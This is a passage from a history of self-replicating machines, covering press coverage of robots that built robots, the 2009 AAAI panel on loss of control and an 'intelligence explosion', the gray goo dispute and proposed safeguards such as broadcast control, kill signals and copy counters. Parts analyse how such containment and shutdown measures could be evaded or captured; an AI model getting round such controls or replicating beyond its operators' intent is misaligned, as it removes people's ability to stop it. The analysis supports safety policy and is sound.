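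Fordahl took the opposite tone. He wrote that the robots "did not take over the world or even vacuum the lab", and he did not mention Joy. Pollack told him that a robot that vacuums a home might cost millions to develop and sell for $5,000, but "you could just hire a minimum-wage worker with a $100 manual vacuum". Pollack was explaining why robots were rare, but his figures also suggest that cleaners' jobs were safe in 2000 because robots cost too much, and the Brandeis research aimed to make robots cheaper. The student paper did make that connection, and raised the most realistic worry about GOLEM when it suggested that cheaper robots might replace people in jobs such as cleaning dorm rooms.

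The student paper's other worries had weaker grounds. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher, called the robots "plastic cockroaches" that might be harder to contain later. He also thought that knowledge from the project could help with biological warfare, since a virus is easier to make than a nuclear weapon. This is Joy's argument about misuse, and it makes sense for microbes, but a program that arranges bars and motors does not help anyone make a disease. The writer also confused biological viruses with computer viruses, imagining that people who wanted a health disaster would download a computer virus and let it run amok. Michael Gorman, a systems engineer, compared the researchers to Dr Frankenstein, who in his telling had thought, "It was just so sweet, we had to do it." That sounds more like the physicist Robert Oppenheimer than Mary Shelley's novel. Oppenheimer said that scientists go ahead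 with a thing when it is "technically sweet". Gorman also took the name GOLEM as a hint that Lipson and Pollack knew they might be creating a monster, and the name does invite that comparison.

### Words for birth and breeding

Almost everyone who wrote about the experiment used the language of family. Time's *A Robot Out of Cyberspace* described a computer building "its own buglike progeny", which was "not quite ready to rule the world". Weiss wrote of "robotic offspring" in an otherwise calm Science News story. NPR's *Robots* (2000) introduced an interview with Lipson by describing a robot that constructs other robots. Traubman wrote that one robot had evolved and then created another. Even *Nature* headed its commentary with a line about evolution in a computer "giving birth to real machines".

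GOLEM's crawlers could not reproduce, so readers who took family words such as "offspring" literally would have wrongly believed that the machines could produce further generations. Computable avoided this misunderstanding by stating that the computer was nowhere near able to copy itself, let alone improve itself, which told readers more about the danger than any comparison with a film.

The BBC's report was the most misleading on this point. Its headline described a robot learning to reproduce. It quoted the researchers as saying that "the only human work" was to tell the simulation what could be manufactured, omitting their exception for snapping in the motors. It also quoted Brooks, who directed MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and had written the commentary in *Nature*, as welcoming a step "towards the ultimate dream of self-reproducing machines".

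Brooks probably wrote "self-evolving machines". The Washington Post quoted the same sentence almost word for word, but with that phrase at the end. *Nature*'s own summary of the issue, which scerir copied to the list, also used the phrase for the subject of Brooks's commentary. Traubman's version, translated back from Hebrew, has machines that "develop independently", which also fits evolving better than reproducing.

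Changing one word replaced the worry about undirected change with a worry about runaway replication, and made it look to the BBC's readers as if a leading roboticist had confirmed the headline.

The following January, again in *Nature*, Brooks (2001) described the work more soberly in *The relationship between matter and life*. He called the automatic production of the robots a "tour de force" and mentioned that people had snapped on the motors by hand.

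### Molecubes and the Slashdot argument

In May 2005 journalists reported on a robot that did copy itself, at least in the sense of stacking ready-made cubes, and many treated it more lightly than GOLEM. Reuters opened *New robots can build other bots, fix themselves* (2005) by announcing that self-replicating robots were "no longer the stuff of science fiction". In *US robot builds copies of itself*, Pease (2005) gave the main limit in his first sentence for the BBC, writing that the robot made its copies "from spare parts". In *New Robot Reproduces on Its Own*, Owen (2005) wrote for National Geographic News that the work might advance nanotechnology and even lead to robots colonising space.

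In *Robot Replicates Itself* (2005), Discovery News asked Mark Yim, who built modular robots at the University of Pennsylvania, what such machines were good for. He imagined one that would crawl into a collapsed building as a snake and then turn into a dome to protect a survivor. The article concluded that biology was still ahead. The Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with technological threats to human survival, kept a copy on its website without comment, which shows that the group was following the news but not that it considered molecubes a threat.

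Sohn's *Machine Copy*, written for young readers, began with the plot of a horror film in which robots "reproduce like crazy" and take over the world. It then reassured them that "far from being nightmarish", according to the researchers, such robots could explore space, clear minefields and repair themselves. But a list of uses does not answer the fear, since a machine can be useful and still get out of hand. The better answer was in Sohn's description of the experiment, where the robot picked up cubes that had "been placed nearby" and so could not keep copying itself if people stopped placing them.

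The robot reported in 2000 could not replicate, yet it got the graver front-page coverage. Timing may be part of the reason. In 2000, Joy's article was less than five months old, and reporters who wanted a critic knew whom to call. By 2005, Lipson was also describing concrete uses to journalists, which gave them something to write about besides robots taking over.

Readers of Slashdot, a technology news site, joked about the Terminator films and spaying robots, but they also took the question of replication more seriously than most reporters did. In the comments on Slashdot's *Self-Replicating Robots* (2005), a minute after the first comment, one reader objected that the robot was only taking pieces of itself that others had already machined. Another said that one might as well call switched-off robots raw material and have a robot press their power buttons. The NASA team had used nearly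 the same example in 1980, with a fuse instead of a power button.

The defenders replied that animals don't start from scratch either, because they rely on plants to process raw materials for them. One anonymous reader added that humans get all their carbon from stars "on a silver platter". The critics answered that people at least gather and harvest their own food, whereas the cubes "merely pop into the frame" of Cornell's video. Someone suggested a better test, in which the robot would have to order the parts, open the box when it arrived and put them together.

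The two sides could not settle the question because replication is a matter of degree, as Lipson had argued. People's control over the supply of cubes was more important for safety.

Within half an hour, one reader explained that molecubes were a long way from grey goo because people had built the pieces first, and contrasted them with the swarm in Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*. Others asked what would happen if a second machine made the cubes from raw materials. Another wrote that he would not worry until robots could build *improved* versions of themselves. One joked that each robot could be given a gun to force the person who assembled it to make another copy.

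### What roboticists told the public

Lipson and Pollack had written in *Nature* that their technology was still many steps away from any danger, but they were blunter in the newspapers. According to the Washington Post, Pollack said there was no danger of the process getting out of hand. "This isn't some out-of-control 'Terminator,'" he added. The two told Haaretz that Joy's scenario was very far from reality.

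"Very far from reality" is a weaker claim than "no danger", because it allows for danger later, and the researchers hoped to keep improving the technology. In the Post's report, Pollack's reassurance came directly before the passage from *Nature* in which he and Lipson looked forward to creatures that would "sustain their own evolution". The Terminator was also easier to dismiss than runaway replication, which requires neither intelligence nor hostility.

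Lipson gave Traubman a better reason for calm, which was that engineers had made great progress with robot bodies but were "very, very behind" on intelligence. He said that Sojourner, the rover that explored Mars in 1997, had the intelligence of a cockroach even though many people had worked on it. He and Pollack still wanted to move on to robots that compete and cooperate, because theoretical work suggested that competition and cooperation drive evolution.

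Some readers noticed that the reassurance depended on the limits of the day. Techdirt's *Here Come the Robots* (2000) filed the story under "run for your lives" and joked that snapping in motors would at least leave some menial work for humans. The researchers had claimed that technical limits made a sudden flood of robots unlikely. A reader who signed himself Penguin remembered the slow modem he had used ten years earlier and wondered how long those limits would last. His question was fair, and "many further steps" did not answer it, though modems are a poor guide to robots because faster computers do not make motors.

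Mataric told Fordahl that designing a body and then manufacturing it was "an amazing feat", but that it was "not at all clear" how to design and make a sensor in the same way. She was talking about a research problem, not safety. Her remark is still more useful than Pollack's, because a robot that senses nothing cannot look for parts, find a power socket or notice a person in its way. Readers who wanted to know whether the technology was becoming more capable could watch for automatically designed sensors.

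Brooks had the most to say about a robot takeover, and said it would not happen. "Reporters always ask me what will happen when the robots get really smart", he wrote in *People are Morphing into Machines* (Brooks, 2000), a short essay for the website Edge. He answered that there would be no ordinary people left for robots to take over from. He pointed to thousands of people with electronic implants in their ears, the first trials of retina chips, and a colleague in his laboratory who walked on two robotic legs. He expected people to keep adding machinery to their bodies, and so to stay "a step ahead" of pure robots.

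This is strange comfort, because it resembles Kurzweil's optimistic forecast, to which Joy had already objected that the result might not be human. Brooks also gave no reason why people with implants would stay ahead. A retinal chip improves a person's sight, but it doesn't let them work all night or be copied. And his argument covers only intelligent rivals, not the danger of having too many stupid machines.

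In *Will man-made robots rise up and demand their rights?*, first published in Time in July 2000, Brooks (2000) wrote that the best humanoid robots could not tell a vacuum cleaner from an ironing board and had less dexterity than a one-year-old. He thought robots might one day want things and have real emotions, since he considered people to be machines too. But he expected engineers to keep household robots free of such complications.

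In the 2001 article in *Nature*, Brooks considered four explanations for why artificial creatures fell so far short of living ones: researchers had set a few parameters wrongly, their models were too simple, their computers were too slow, or they were missing some principle nobody had yet imagined. He doubted the first two. He thought it unlikely, for instance, that neural networks would work much better with five layers than with three, or that artificial evolution would work much better with populations of 100,000. If a principle was missing, GOLEM could run for ever without producing anything much like an animal. But he also allowed that faster computers might be enough, so his analysis does not rule out a takeover.

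Lipson later sounded less certain. He told Gizmodo that an evolvable system was "the ultimate artificial intelligence", needing only electricity and computing power, and that it was "both scary and promising". Iida, whose Cambridge robot built small "child" robots, complained in 2015 that people often described robotics research as a march towards a *Terminator* apocalypse. Pollack had responded to the same film fifteen years earlier. In *Is it dangerous to have robots evolving by themselves?*, Iida (2015) argued that too much fear could stifle research, though he also wanted close monitoring of any AI able to design future versions of itself.

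### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

To address these fears, Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel in 2008 on the long-term future of the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the co-chairs, Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell. Most of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975.

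The panel's subject was artificial intelligence in general. Its interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), discussed loss of control and an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. It did not discuss robots that build copies of themselves, and mentioned self-copying only in computer viruses and worms, which the panel thought criminals or hostile governments might one day use AI to make more sophisticated.

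The panellists were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about "large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". They recommended telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The interim report's only explanation is a remark that progress in AI had been somewhat disappointing. Some panellists still wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion and estimate its likelihood, and the group as a whole favoured work on verifying how complex systems behave.

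The panel presented highlights at a conference in Pasadena on 15 July, according to the programme of IJCAI (2009). Ten days later John Markoff reported on the study in the New York Times under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", although most of the scientists did not worry about that. The parts of his article reproduced in the blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009) are more measured than the headline. Markoff wrote about criminals exploiting AI, about jobs, and about Horvitz's belief that computer scientists had to respond to the idea of AI systems running amok. He named Joy among the scientists who found the prospect of machines surpassing people "plausible and unnerving".

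Markoff also reported that the meeting had changed the thinking of one panellist, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, who had arrived believing that Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. Mitchell wanted to speak out about the collection of personal data, however, rather than the dangers Joy had predicted. The blogger was pleased that people were mocking Joy less. He thought the meeting sounded dull until he read the panel's official mission, which was more ambitious than he had gathered from the newspaper.

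Horvitz and Selman blamed much of the public anxiety on futurists and on popular novels and films about robots out of control. They were partly right. Fiction supplied the jokes, many of the headlines and the BBC's picture, and Brooks's remark about reporters suggests that it also shaped their questions. But most journalists mentioned the Terminator to say that the Brandeis robots were nothing like it. The serious worry in the New York Times and Haaretz came from Joy, and the misleading words about reproduction came partly from the scientists. Films did not start the fear either. Taylor and Dorin trace ideas about self-reproducing and evolving machines back to well before the digital computer, though some of that early writing, such as Butler's *Erewhon*, was also fiction. Fiction's main effect was to draw attention to the hostile, intelligent machine. Dyson's colliding barges, which had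 not appeared in any film, would have been a better picture of what self-replicating machines might do.

The panel's claim that concern was growing among the general population is harder to judge, because Horvitz and Selman cited no survey. Newspaper stories are evidence of what editors expected to interest people, and the Slashdot commenters were a few hundred enthusiasts, many of them joking, so neither source can show how many people feared such robots.

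About five years later, Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had seen no great urgency, and that warnings from outside the field had seemed alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Since then, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear. He also credited neural networks, whose basic ideas dated from the 1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Brooks had allowed for that possibility in 2001. None of Selman's reasons involved machines that copy themselves. The panel's work led to a longer project in 2014, according to Horvitz (2014) in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*.

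## The "gray goo" dispute and the rules proposed for replicators

Between 2002 and 2004, several years before the AAAI panel met, politicians and scientific academies argued about self-replicating machines in debates about nanotechnology. They were concerned with the molecule-sized replicator that Drexler had warned about in 1986, which nobody had built, rather than the LEGO robots at Johns Hopkins. The safety rules that resulted were also written for molecule-sized replicators, although most of them would suit larger robots just as well.

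### From a thriller to the Royal Society

In Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, published in November 2002, a swarm of self-replicating nanorobots escapes into the desert, and the hero tries to destroy it. The machines replicate out of control, evolve without direction, and grow cleverer as they multiply. Engineers felt they had to respond. In *Modeling Kinematic Cellular Automata*, a study of replicating machines for NASA, Toth-Fejel (2004) called the novel technologically implausible, but complained that since its publication nanoscale replicators in particular had tended to frighten people "into inactivity or relinquishment".

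In the spring of 2003, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles, now the King, was worried about nanotechnology. Accounts of what he said differ. Prost (2004), in *Nanosciences et nanotechnologies possibilités et incertitudes*, a summary for the French embassy in London, wrote that *Prey* had influenced him and that he had raised the possibility of gray goo wiping out life on Earth. The Green Liberal Democrats, an environmental group within a British political party, wrote in *Will grey goo take over the world?* that he had only asked questions and that the idea of gray goo came from Drexler's book. Charles wrote in the Independent on Sunday in July 2004 that he had never used the expression "gray goo" and did not believe that self-replicating robots would devour the planet.

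By then the Prince was comparing nanotechnology to thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects around 1960. In Physics World, a scientist who sat on the official inquiry into nanotechnology complained about the "extraordinary media fuss" over this, and recalled the headlines about doom that had followed the Prince's first intervention. But thalidomide is a much better comparison than gray goo, because companies sold it before anyone knew that it harmed unborn children, and they could make the same mistake with a new material that doesn't replicate.

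Campaigners and companies also disagreed about why the subject had become so heated. The ETC Group, a campaigning organisation based in Canada, claimed that industry attacked the idea of self-replicating nanorobots because it feared a public backlash. Companies did have that motive, because gray goo was bad publicity, but their criticism could still be correct.

In June 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society (the national academy of sciences) and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reports that many people at a workshop for the study thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. Some were more concerned that nanotubes and other very small particles might harm health in unpredictable ways. In a book published the same year, the Astronomer Royal,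 Martin Rees, wrote that gray goo broke no known physical law. Bacteria show that he was right about small replicators in general, but the people at the workshop were considering mechanical ones, which there was more reason to doubt.

The two academies published their final report on 29 July 2004. The working group judged self-replicating machines too far in the future to concern regulators. This was a sensible way to set priorities, since factories were already making nanotubes and nobody was making nanorobots. But this judgement about timing left open what regulators should do if somebody came closer to building a self-replicating machine.

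### Drexler against Smalley

In December 2003, the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* published the best-known debate over whether anyone could build Drexler's assembler. Drexler's opponent was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. Smalley had two main objections. He argued that to control a chemical reaction atom by atom, an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" in a space too small to hold them. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so the atoms they carried would stick to them. People call these the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems.

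Drexler answered that his assembler would have no such fingers. It would hold whole reactive molecules and bring them together in the right position, much as enzymes already do. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and make only the sorts of material found in living things. He also thought that pushing two molecules together does not determine how they will react. He accused Drexler of frightening children with a monster that could not exist.

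Toth-Fejel sided with Drexler on the chemistry. He thought Smalley had overlooked how closely the working end of a nanorobot would resemble an enzyme. The main difference, in his view, was that enzymes can also work in very disorderly surroundings. But he said the dispute did not affect his own design, because ordinary chemistry could supply the parts if assemblers could not.

Smalley's objections apply mainly to a machine that can build almost anything. A replicator needs to build only its own parts, which is considerably easier, as Toth-Fejel pointed out in another context. Smalley's argument gives good reason to doubt that Drexler's assembler is possible, and if he was right, nobody will ever make gray goo out of diamond. But somebody might still make a dangerous replicator out of proteins, such as an engineered microbe.

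Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) sets out the intuition behind gray goo. A cell relies on random collisions to move molecules around, while engineers can use pipes and the best materials available, so a synthetic organism ought to outcompete a natural one. This argument has the same flaw as Drexler's comparison between leaves and solar cells. Random collisions move molecules slowly, but they happen on their own, so a cell does not have to build any pipes before it can divide.

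### Factories instead of free-living replicators

In June 2004 Drexler himself argued that the world should worry less about gray goo. With Chris Phoenix, director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, he published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. Its abstract and a press release appear in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004).

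Early writers on nanotechnology had assumed that making useful quantities of anything would require enormous numbers of tiny machines, and that the machines would have to make one another. Phoenix and Drexler proposed a desktop factory instead. Tiny machines fixed in place would make small blocks, slightly larger machines would join these into bigger blocks, and so on until the factory delivered a finished product. Ralph Merkle had worked out this scheme, called convergent assembly, in the 1990s. None of the machines could copy itself, and one removed from the factory would be as inert as a light bulb removed from its socket.

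Such a factory could still make the parts of a second one, just as blacksmiths used tools to make better tools, and this is why the paper has "exponential" in its title. By Adams and Lipson's measure, it would count as a strong self-replicator. Its safety comes from sitting on a desk and depending on people for power, materials, instructions and the decision to build another. Bowyer's RepRap spread in much the same way.

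Phoenix and Drexler argued that free-living replicators would be harder to design than factories and worse at making things, so manufacturers would have no reason to develop them. In their view, governments could therefore ban anything resembling a dangerous replicator without losing anything useful. People who wanted to do harm would find ordinary weapons easier to build with the new technology, and armies would be more likely to pay for those. They concluded that the subject belonged with arms control.

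Newspapers treated this as a recantation. The BBC's headline was "Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'", and Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term. But he had described non-biological factories twelve years earlier, in his 1992 technical book *Nanosystems*. Few people outside the field had noticed that this design was less frightening than the one they associated with him.

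Phoenix's organisation explained in more detail why an accident was unlikely, in a passage that Freitas (2006) quotes at length in *Molecular Manufacturing*. Gray goo would need five abilities in one small package: moving through the environment, protecting itself with a shell, carrying a complete set of plans and a computer to read them, breaking down whatever it found into simple feedstock, and building copies from that feedstock. A machine in a nanofactory does only the last of these, or a small part of it, and nobody is likely to add the other four by mistake.

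This is a good argument against the idea of a factory that turns into goo overnight, but it does not cover somebody who sets out to build a replicator. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler wrote that nobody had an incentive to do the difficult engineering, which is too strong a claim. Phoenix's own organisation thought that blackmailers might find a use for gray goo and that irresponsible hobbyists might release it for the same reasons people release computer viruses. Freitas argued that even if free-living replicators are undesirable, inefficient and unnecessary, it does not follow that nobody will build them.

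Misuse and accident may also be harder to separate than Phoenix and Drexler's argument suggests. Robert Morris wrote his 1988 program on purpose, but it did far more damage than he could control. Replicators would also become easier to build over time, partly because a nanofactory able to make almost anything would be an excellent tool for making their parts. Phoenix and Drexler were right that deliberate misuse matters more than accident, so the safety of their factory removes less of the danger than it first appears to.

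### The Foresight Guidelines

Members of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded with Christine Peterson in 1986, had been discussing regulation since the early 1990s. In February 1999, Foresight and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a research organisation with many of the same people, held a weekend workshop in Monterey, California, to draft rules. Drexler, Merkle, Peterson and Glenn Reynolds took part, as did Neil Jacobstein, who led most of the later revisions.

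They were still debating whether the draft was ready for wide publication when Joy's article appeared, according to the history in the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines*. They invited Joy to a discussion in May 2000. He made several suggestions, including one about requiring developers to have insurance, and Jacobstein put the results into draft 3.7, dated 4 June 2000. Joy may have been more flexible than his critics supposed, since a month or so after calling for relinquishment he was helping to improve rules for people who did not intend to relinquish anything.

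Jacobstein rewrote the rules as version 4 in 2004, with Reynolds editing and Drexler reviewing the draft. These are the main provisions of the two versions:

| Subject | Draft 3.7 (2000) | Version 4 (2004) |
|---|---|---|
| Use of replicators | No replicator able to copy itself in a natural environment | No replicators in molecular manufacturing; elsewhere only in "approved and controlled circumstances" |
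| Evolution | Discouraged, especially outside sealed laboratories | Impossible by design |
| Supplies | A single artificial fuel or "vitamins" not found in nature | Needs that people must meet deliberately |
| Instructions | Encryption, so that a copying error ruins the plan | The same |
| Tracing | Audit trails and limits on proliferation | The same |
| Access | Products open to all unless they threaten global security; manufacturing technology only for people who accept the rules | Special-purpose machines open to all unless they pose a specific risk; replicating technology only for people who accept the rules |
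| Incentives | Cheaper insurance for those who comply and a commercial disadvantage for those who refuse | The same, with scorecards for self-assessment |

The most important change, in the first row, came from Phoenix and Drexler's paper. In 2000 the drafters explained how to make a replicator safely, but in 2004 they asked manufacturers not to use one at all. They kept the older rules in case somebody used one anyway.

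Nothing enforced either version. Version 4 consists of three scorecards, for professionals, companies and governments, on which users award themselves up to five points for each rule. Because the points are added together, a laboratory could ignore both rules against self-replicating machines on the professionals' card and still give itself 30 points out of 40. The drafters hoped that later versions might lead to inspections, certificates for laboratories and legal penalties.

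Foresight's guidelines followed a model from biology, the rules that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in the 1970s for research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists splice genes from different organisms. Even privately funded laboratories, which did not have to follow the NIH rules, submitted their experiments for review. But the NIH had thousands of laboratories to regulate and could withhold money from the ones it funded. Foresight had no comparable power, and there were no experiments with nanoscale replicators for it to review. James Von Ehr, head of the nanotechnology company Zyvex, suggested that grant-making agencies, "even military ones", should require researchers to pledge to follow Foresight's guidelines, which would have given the guidelines some of the same force.

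In June 2000, Zyvex became the first company to support the principles. This was not very strong evidence that industry accepted them, because Freitas and Merkle both worked there and had helped to draft them. Freeman Dyson, who had himself imagined replicators that would cover deserts, thought the guidelines "a bit too cautious" but noted that people could relax them later, as biologists had relaxed theirs.

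The guidelines came closest to becoming official in Washington. Freitas and Merkle report that Peterson and Ray Kurzweil testified to a House of Representatives committee in April 2003, and that the guidelines were used in writing an amendment to a bill on nanotechnology research. The bill, which the House passed in May, called for a study, within six years, of whether safe nanotechnology required standards, covering self-replicating machines, their release into natural environments, encryption and defences.

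The final law dropped the question about the safety of replicators and required only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible for manufacturing. Reynolds pointed out that self-assembling devices already existed, so on a narrow reading Congress might as well have ordered a study of whether computer chips were feasible. However, the National Science Foundation gave $1.3 million in 2003 to researchers at the University of South Carolina, who planned to study self-replication among other ethical and social questions.

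### How the safeguards would work

Freitas and Merkle call a replicator "inherently safe" if it cannot evolve and does not compete with living things for resources. They argue that a designer can make a replicator safe in this sense by removing abilities a free-living organism needs. Each proposed safeguard removes a different ability.

**Broadcast architecture**, which Kurzweil had recommended in his reply to Joy, removes the plans from the constructors. A central computer sends out one simple instruction at a time, for example as pulses of pressure, and many small constructors each carry it out without storing it. Freitas and Merkle compare this to a living cell, in which DNA in the nucleus sends chemical messages to as many as ten million ribosomes, the structures that build proteins. Such messages can be blocked in practice. In one experiment, biologists intercepted the instructions for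 a particular protein and cut its production by 98 per cent.

Under broadcast architecture, a constructor that escaped would stop because no signal would reach it. It would also carry no plan, so it could not pass on mistakes in one. The design guards against these accidents but makes misuse hardly any more difficult. Anyone who runs the transmitter, including an intruder who takes it over, can order all the constructors to do anything they are capable of. Somebody who stole a constructor could build another transmitter. The NASA team had worried in 1980 about an enemy slipping false signals into its lunar factory, and broadcast architecture makes that kind of attack more rewarding because every machine obeys the same source. In a way, the Johns Hopkins students' remote-controlled robots of 2002 used this architecture.

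**Artificial feedstock** means making a replicator depend on a fuel or a "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so that it runs out of supplies once it leaves the factory. Molecubes had this protection without being designed for it, because they needed ready-made cubes and a powered table. Freitas and Merkle give another example in their account of JohnnyVon, a computer simulation in which chains of simple units copy themselves out of loose units. The chains cannot make new units, so the operator of a physical version could stop the copying by shutting the plant that supplied them.

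Requiring a vitamin protects the living world well if the vitamin is hard to find. Freitas and Merkle wanted their own assembler to run on simple hydrocarbons such as acetylene or butane, so that it would not compete with living things for carbon. But butane occurs in natural gas, and people store it in tanks and cigarette lighters. A replicator that needed only butane would leave forests alone but could still consume the fuel in a depot, so it would need a rarer vitamin as well. Even a rare vitamin would not stop someone who could manufacture it or redesign the replicator to work without it.

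**Designs that cannot evolve** guard against undirected change. Foresight's drafters proposed encrypting the stored plan so that a single copying error would turn the whole plan into nonsense. A faulty copy would then not work at all, whereas in nature it might be slightly different and occasionally better. Toth-Fejel still preferred the error-checking he had recommended in his reply to Joy, which used codes that also repair damaged data. He thought these codes vastly superior to their equivalents in living cells.

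One of the two methods destroys a damaged plan, while the other repairs it. In Freitas and Merkle's discussion of replication control, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warns that "error tolerance is the root of all evolvability". He meant that a machine that keeps working despite faults can accumulate them, and that even a simple feedback mechanism might have a hidden tendency to push the system in some direction. Encryption avoids the buildup of faults, but it protects only a machine that has a plan. The circuit-copying machines that Suthakorn and Chirikjian's students built in 2003 read the original directly, so they had no stored description to encrypt.

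Neither method limits the number of machines, so replicators that never mutate can still multiply out of control.

Central control and outside shutdown are meant to make a replicator easier to stop. Freitas and Merkle recommend a single controller because a system with many local controllers is tougher and adapts better, which also makes it harder to stop. For shutdown, they cite the rules of *BattleBots*, a television contest between armed robots, which required each robot to cut the power to its motors and weapons within one second of losing its operator's radio signal.

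This arrangement is better than an ordinary off switch, which leaves the machine running if the receiver breaks or the stop signal doesn't arrive. A *BattleBots* machine needs a continuous signal to keep going, so most faults stop it. This prevents runaway copying as long as the operator wants the copying to end. An operator with bad intentions will keep transmitting, and an intruder needs to capture only the single controller. It also doesn't work against a machine with the four abilities that the NASA team identified, because that machine could find the mechanism and rebuild itself without it.

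Designers can also put the veto inside the replicator. Plant scientists have tried this with tobacco by inserting a gene that kills seeds and a second gene that suppresses the first. The modified plants breed normally among themselves, but when they cross with ordinary tobacco, the two genes separate and the resulting seeds cannot grow. This prevents the modification from spreading to neighbouring fields but does not stop the modified plants from reproducing. Freitas and Merkle report that related methods in commercial crops had only limited success.

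### Checking a design against the rules

The team behind Toth-Fejel's report, at the defence company General Dynamics, was probably the first to check a replicator design against the guidelines. NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts funded the study, which ran from October 2003 to March 2004. Freitas and Matthew Moses, who had built the snap-together constructor for his master's thesis, were consultants.

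The team designed a machine made of many small identical cells that could slide over one another, pass messages by light and do simple calculations. Groups of cells would form three subsystems: one to carry parts, one to join them and one to control the other two. The team expected to need millions of cells but found that one or two thousand would be enough. It calculated that the whole machine would be less complex than a Pentium IV, a common computer chip of the time, and found "no major roadblocks". The team simulated parts of the design but did not build a working replicator.

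The Foresight Institute's *Study finds self-replicating nanomachines feasible* reports that the study evaluated its designs against the guidelines, and quotes Peterson, who was pleased that they complied. The design's feedstock is an obvious safeguard, because the machine, like von Neumann's, assembles ready-made parts. The team stated that the machine could not freely make or break chemical bonds, so it could not turn soil or leaves into cells.

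The check was not independent, because Freitas had helped draft the rules and consulted on the design, while Peterson ran the organisation that published them. The report also went well beyond machines that depend on supplied parts. Its ideal case was a single machine on Mars that copied itself from rocks and sunlight until, after twenty years, its descendants covered the planet. Version 4 would allow that only in approved circumstances, and no one had said who would approve them. Toth-Fejel did write that fully autonomous replication from raw materials was "possibly not desirable".

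### Freitas and Reynolds on bans

Any of these safeguards works only if the builder includes it, which raises the question of whether governments should ban the technology. Freitas argued in 2006 that a general ban on molecular manufacturing would make the world more dangerous. Like More and Kurzweil before him, he thought that such a ban would fail somewhere and would mainly stop law-abiding researchers. He added that those researchers are the most likely to develop defences, so the ban would leave the world with no defences against attackers.

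He had instead proposed a narrower ban in 2000, calling for an immediate international moratorium on "autonomous foraging replicators" made of non-biological hardware, but not on computer simulations or biological replicators. He thought governments should regulate the rest according to risk, as they do with fireworks and explosives: anyone can buy a highway flare, professionals need a licence for larger explosives, and treaties restrict nuclear ones.

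Freitas argued against a general ban because terrorists would ignore it, but they would ignore his narrower ban too. His best reply is that a narrow ban prevents very little legitimate work. If Phoenix and Drexler were right that factories can do everything useful, honest engineers lose nothing by giving up free-living replicators, and they can keep working on defences. For people who break the law, he relied on monitoring and rapid response, which he compared to a city's fire protection, from kitchen extinguishers to aircraft. He wrote that these measures would be at least as exhaustive as a city's and "may be equally effective", which is appropriately cautious given that no such system exists yet.

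The narrow ban would also need a careful definition. Read literally, "autonomous foraging replicators" might include the Johns Hopkins robot of 2003, which drove around a painted floor by itself and collected the parts for its copy. Freitas surely did not mean to ban this robot. A usable law would have to specify where the machine can forage and whether it can find its parts in a natural environment.

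Freitas was less careful when he argued that people have lived with replicators for thousands of years and have "successfully managed" the risks. We do depend on yeast, crops and cattle, and since 1982 on engineered bacteria that make insulin. But the same history includes the Black Death, which killed at least a third of the people of Europe. Freitas admitted, in a remark about invasive species, that the living world needs time to adapt to new replicators and that people may have to step in.

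In 2000, Joy called the idea of a defensive nanotechnological shield "outlandishly dangerous". Freitas noted with some satisfaction that by late 2003 Joy was telling Wired that people should do what they could to "give the good guys a head start". This is close to Freitas's position, though Joy did not say the head start should be a shield.

Reynolds, a law professor and Foresight board member, used a historical example to argue against bans. In 1875 Britain outlawed private experiments with explosives and rockets. He wrote that, as a result, German missiles bombarded London in the Second World War and not the other way round. The law did hold back British rocket enthusiasts in the 1930s, but the V-2 came from a large German army programme, and nothing in the Act prevented the British army from starting one. The example does show that banning hobbyists does not stop a government, which is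 perhaps a bigger problem for Freitas's narrow ban than for the general one. In a 2003 law review article, Reynolds compared a complete ban, restriction to the military, and light regulation of civilian research, and preferred the last.

His more useful contribution was an analysis of treaties by his law students, which he provided for version 4 of the guidelines. It suggested that existing arms-control agreements might not cover weapons made with molecular nanotechnology. A mechanical replicator is neither a germ nor a poison, so treaties on biological and chemical weapons may not apply to it. Foresight's drafters thought it would be wrong to add the whole technology to the weapons treaties, because it is a way of making things, but that it might be right to add particular uses. They could not agree to back any specific treaty. They also warned that if a ban were 99.99 per cent effective,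 the remaining 0.01 per cent would develop the technology alone. The same warning applies to voluntary guidelines, which people can ignore.

### Ellery's limit on copying

Alex Ellery, the engineer who has tried to print motors and electronics from lunar materials, revived the idea of counting copies by proposing limits on copying modelled on biology. Most human cells can divide only a certain number of times because their telomeres, the caps on the ends of their chromosomes, get shorter with each division. When the telomeres are too short, the cell stops dividing.

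The NASA team's counter dropped by one with each generation, which limited the number of generations but not the number of daughters the first machine could make. When a cell divides, both of the resulting cells have shorter telomeres. A replicator that followed this rule would lower its own counter as well as its copy's, so a counter starting at *n* would limit the whole population to 2ⁿ machines. Starting at 10 allows 1,024 machines, which a lunar factory could probably use. Starting at 30 allows over a billion, so the limit protects people only if the starting number is low.

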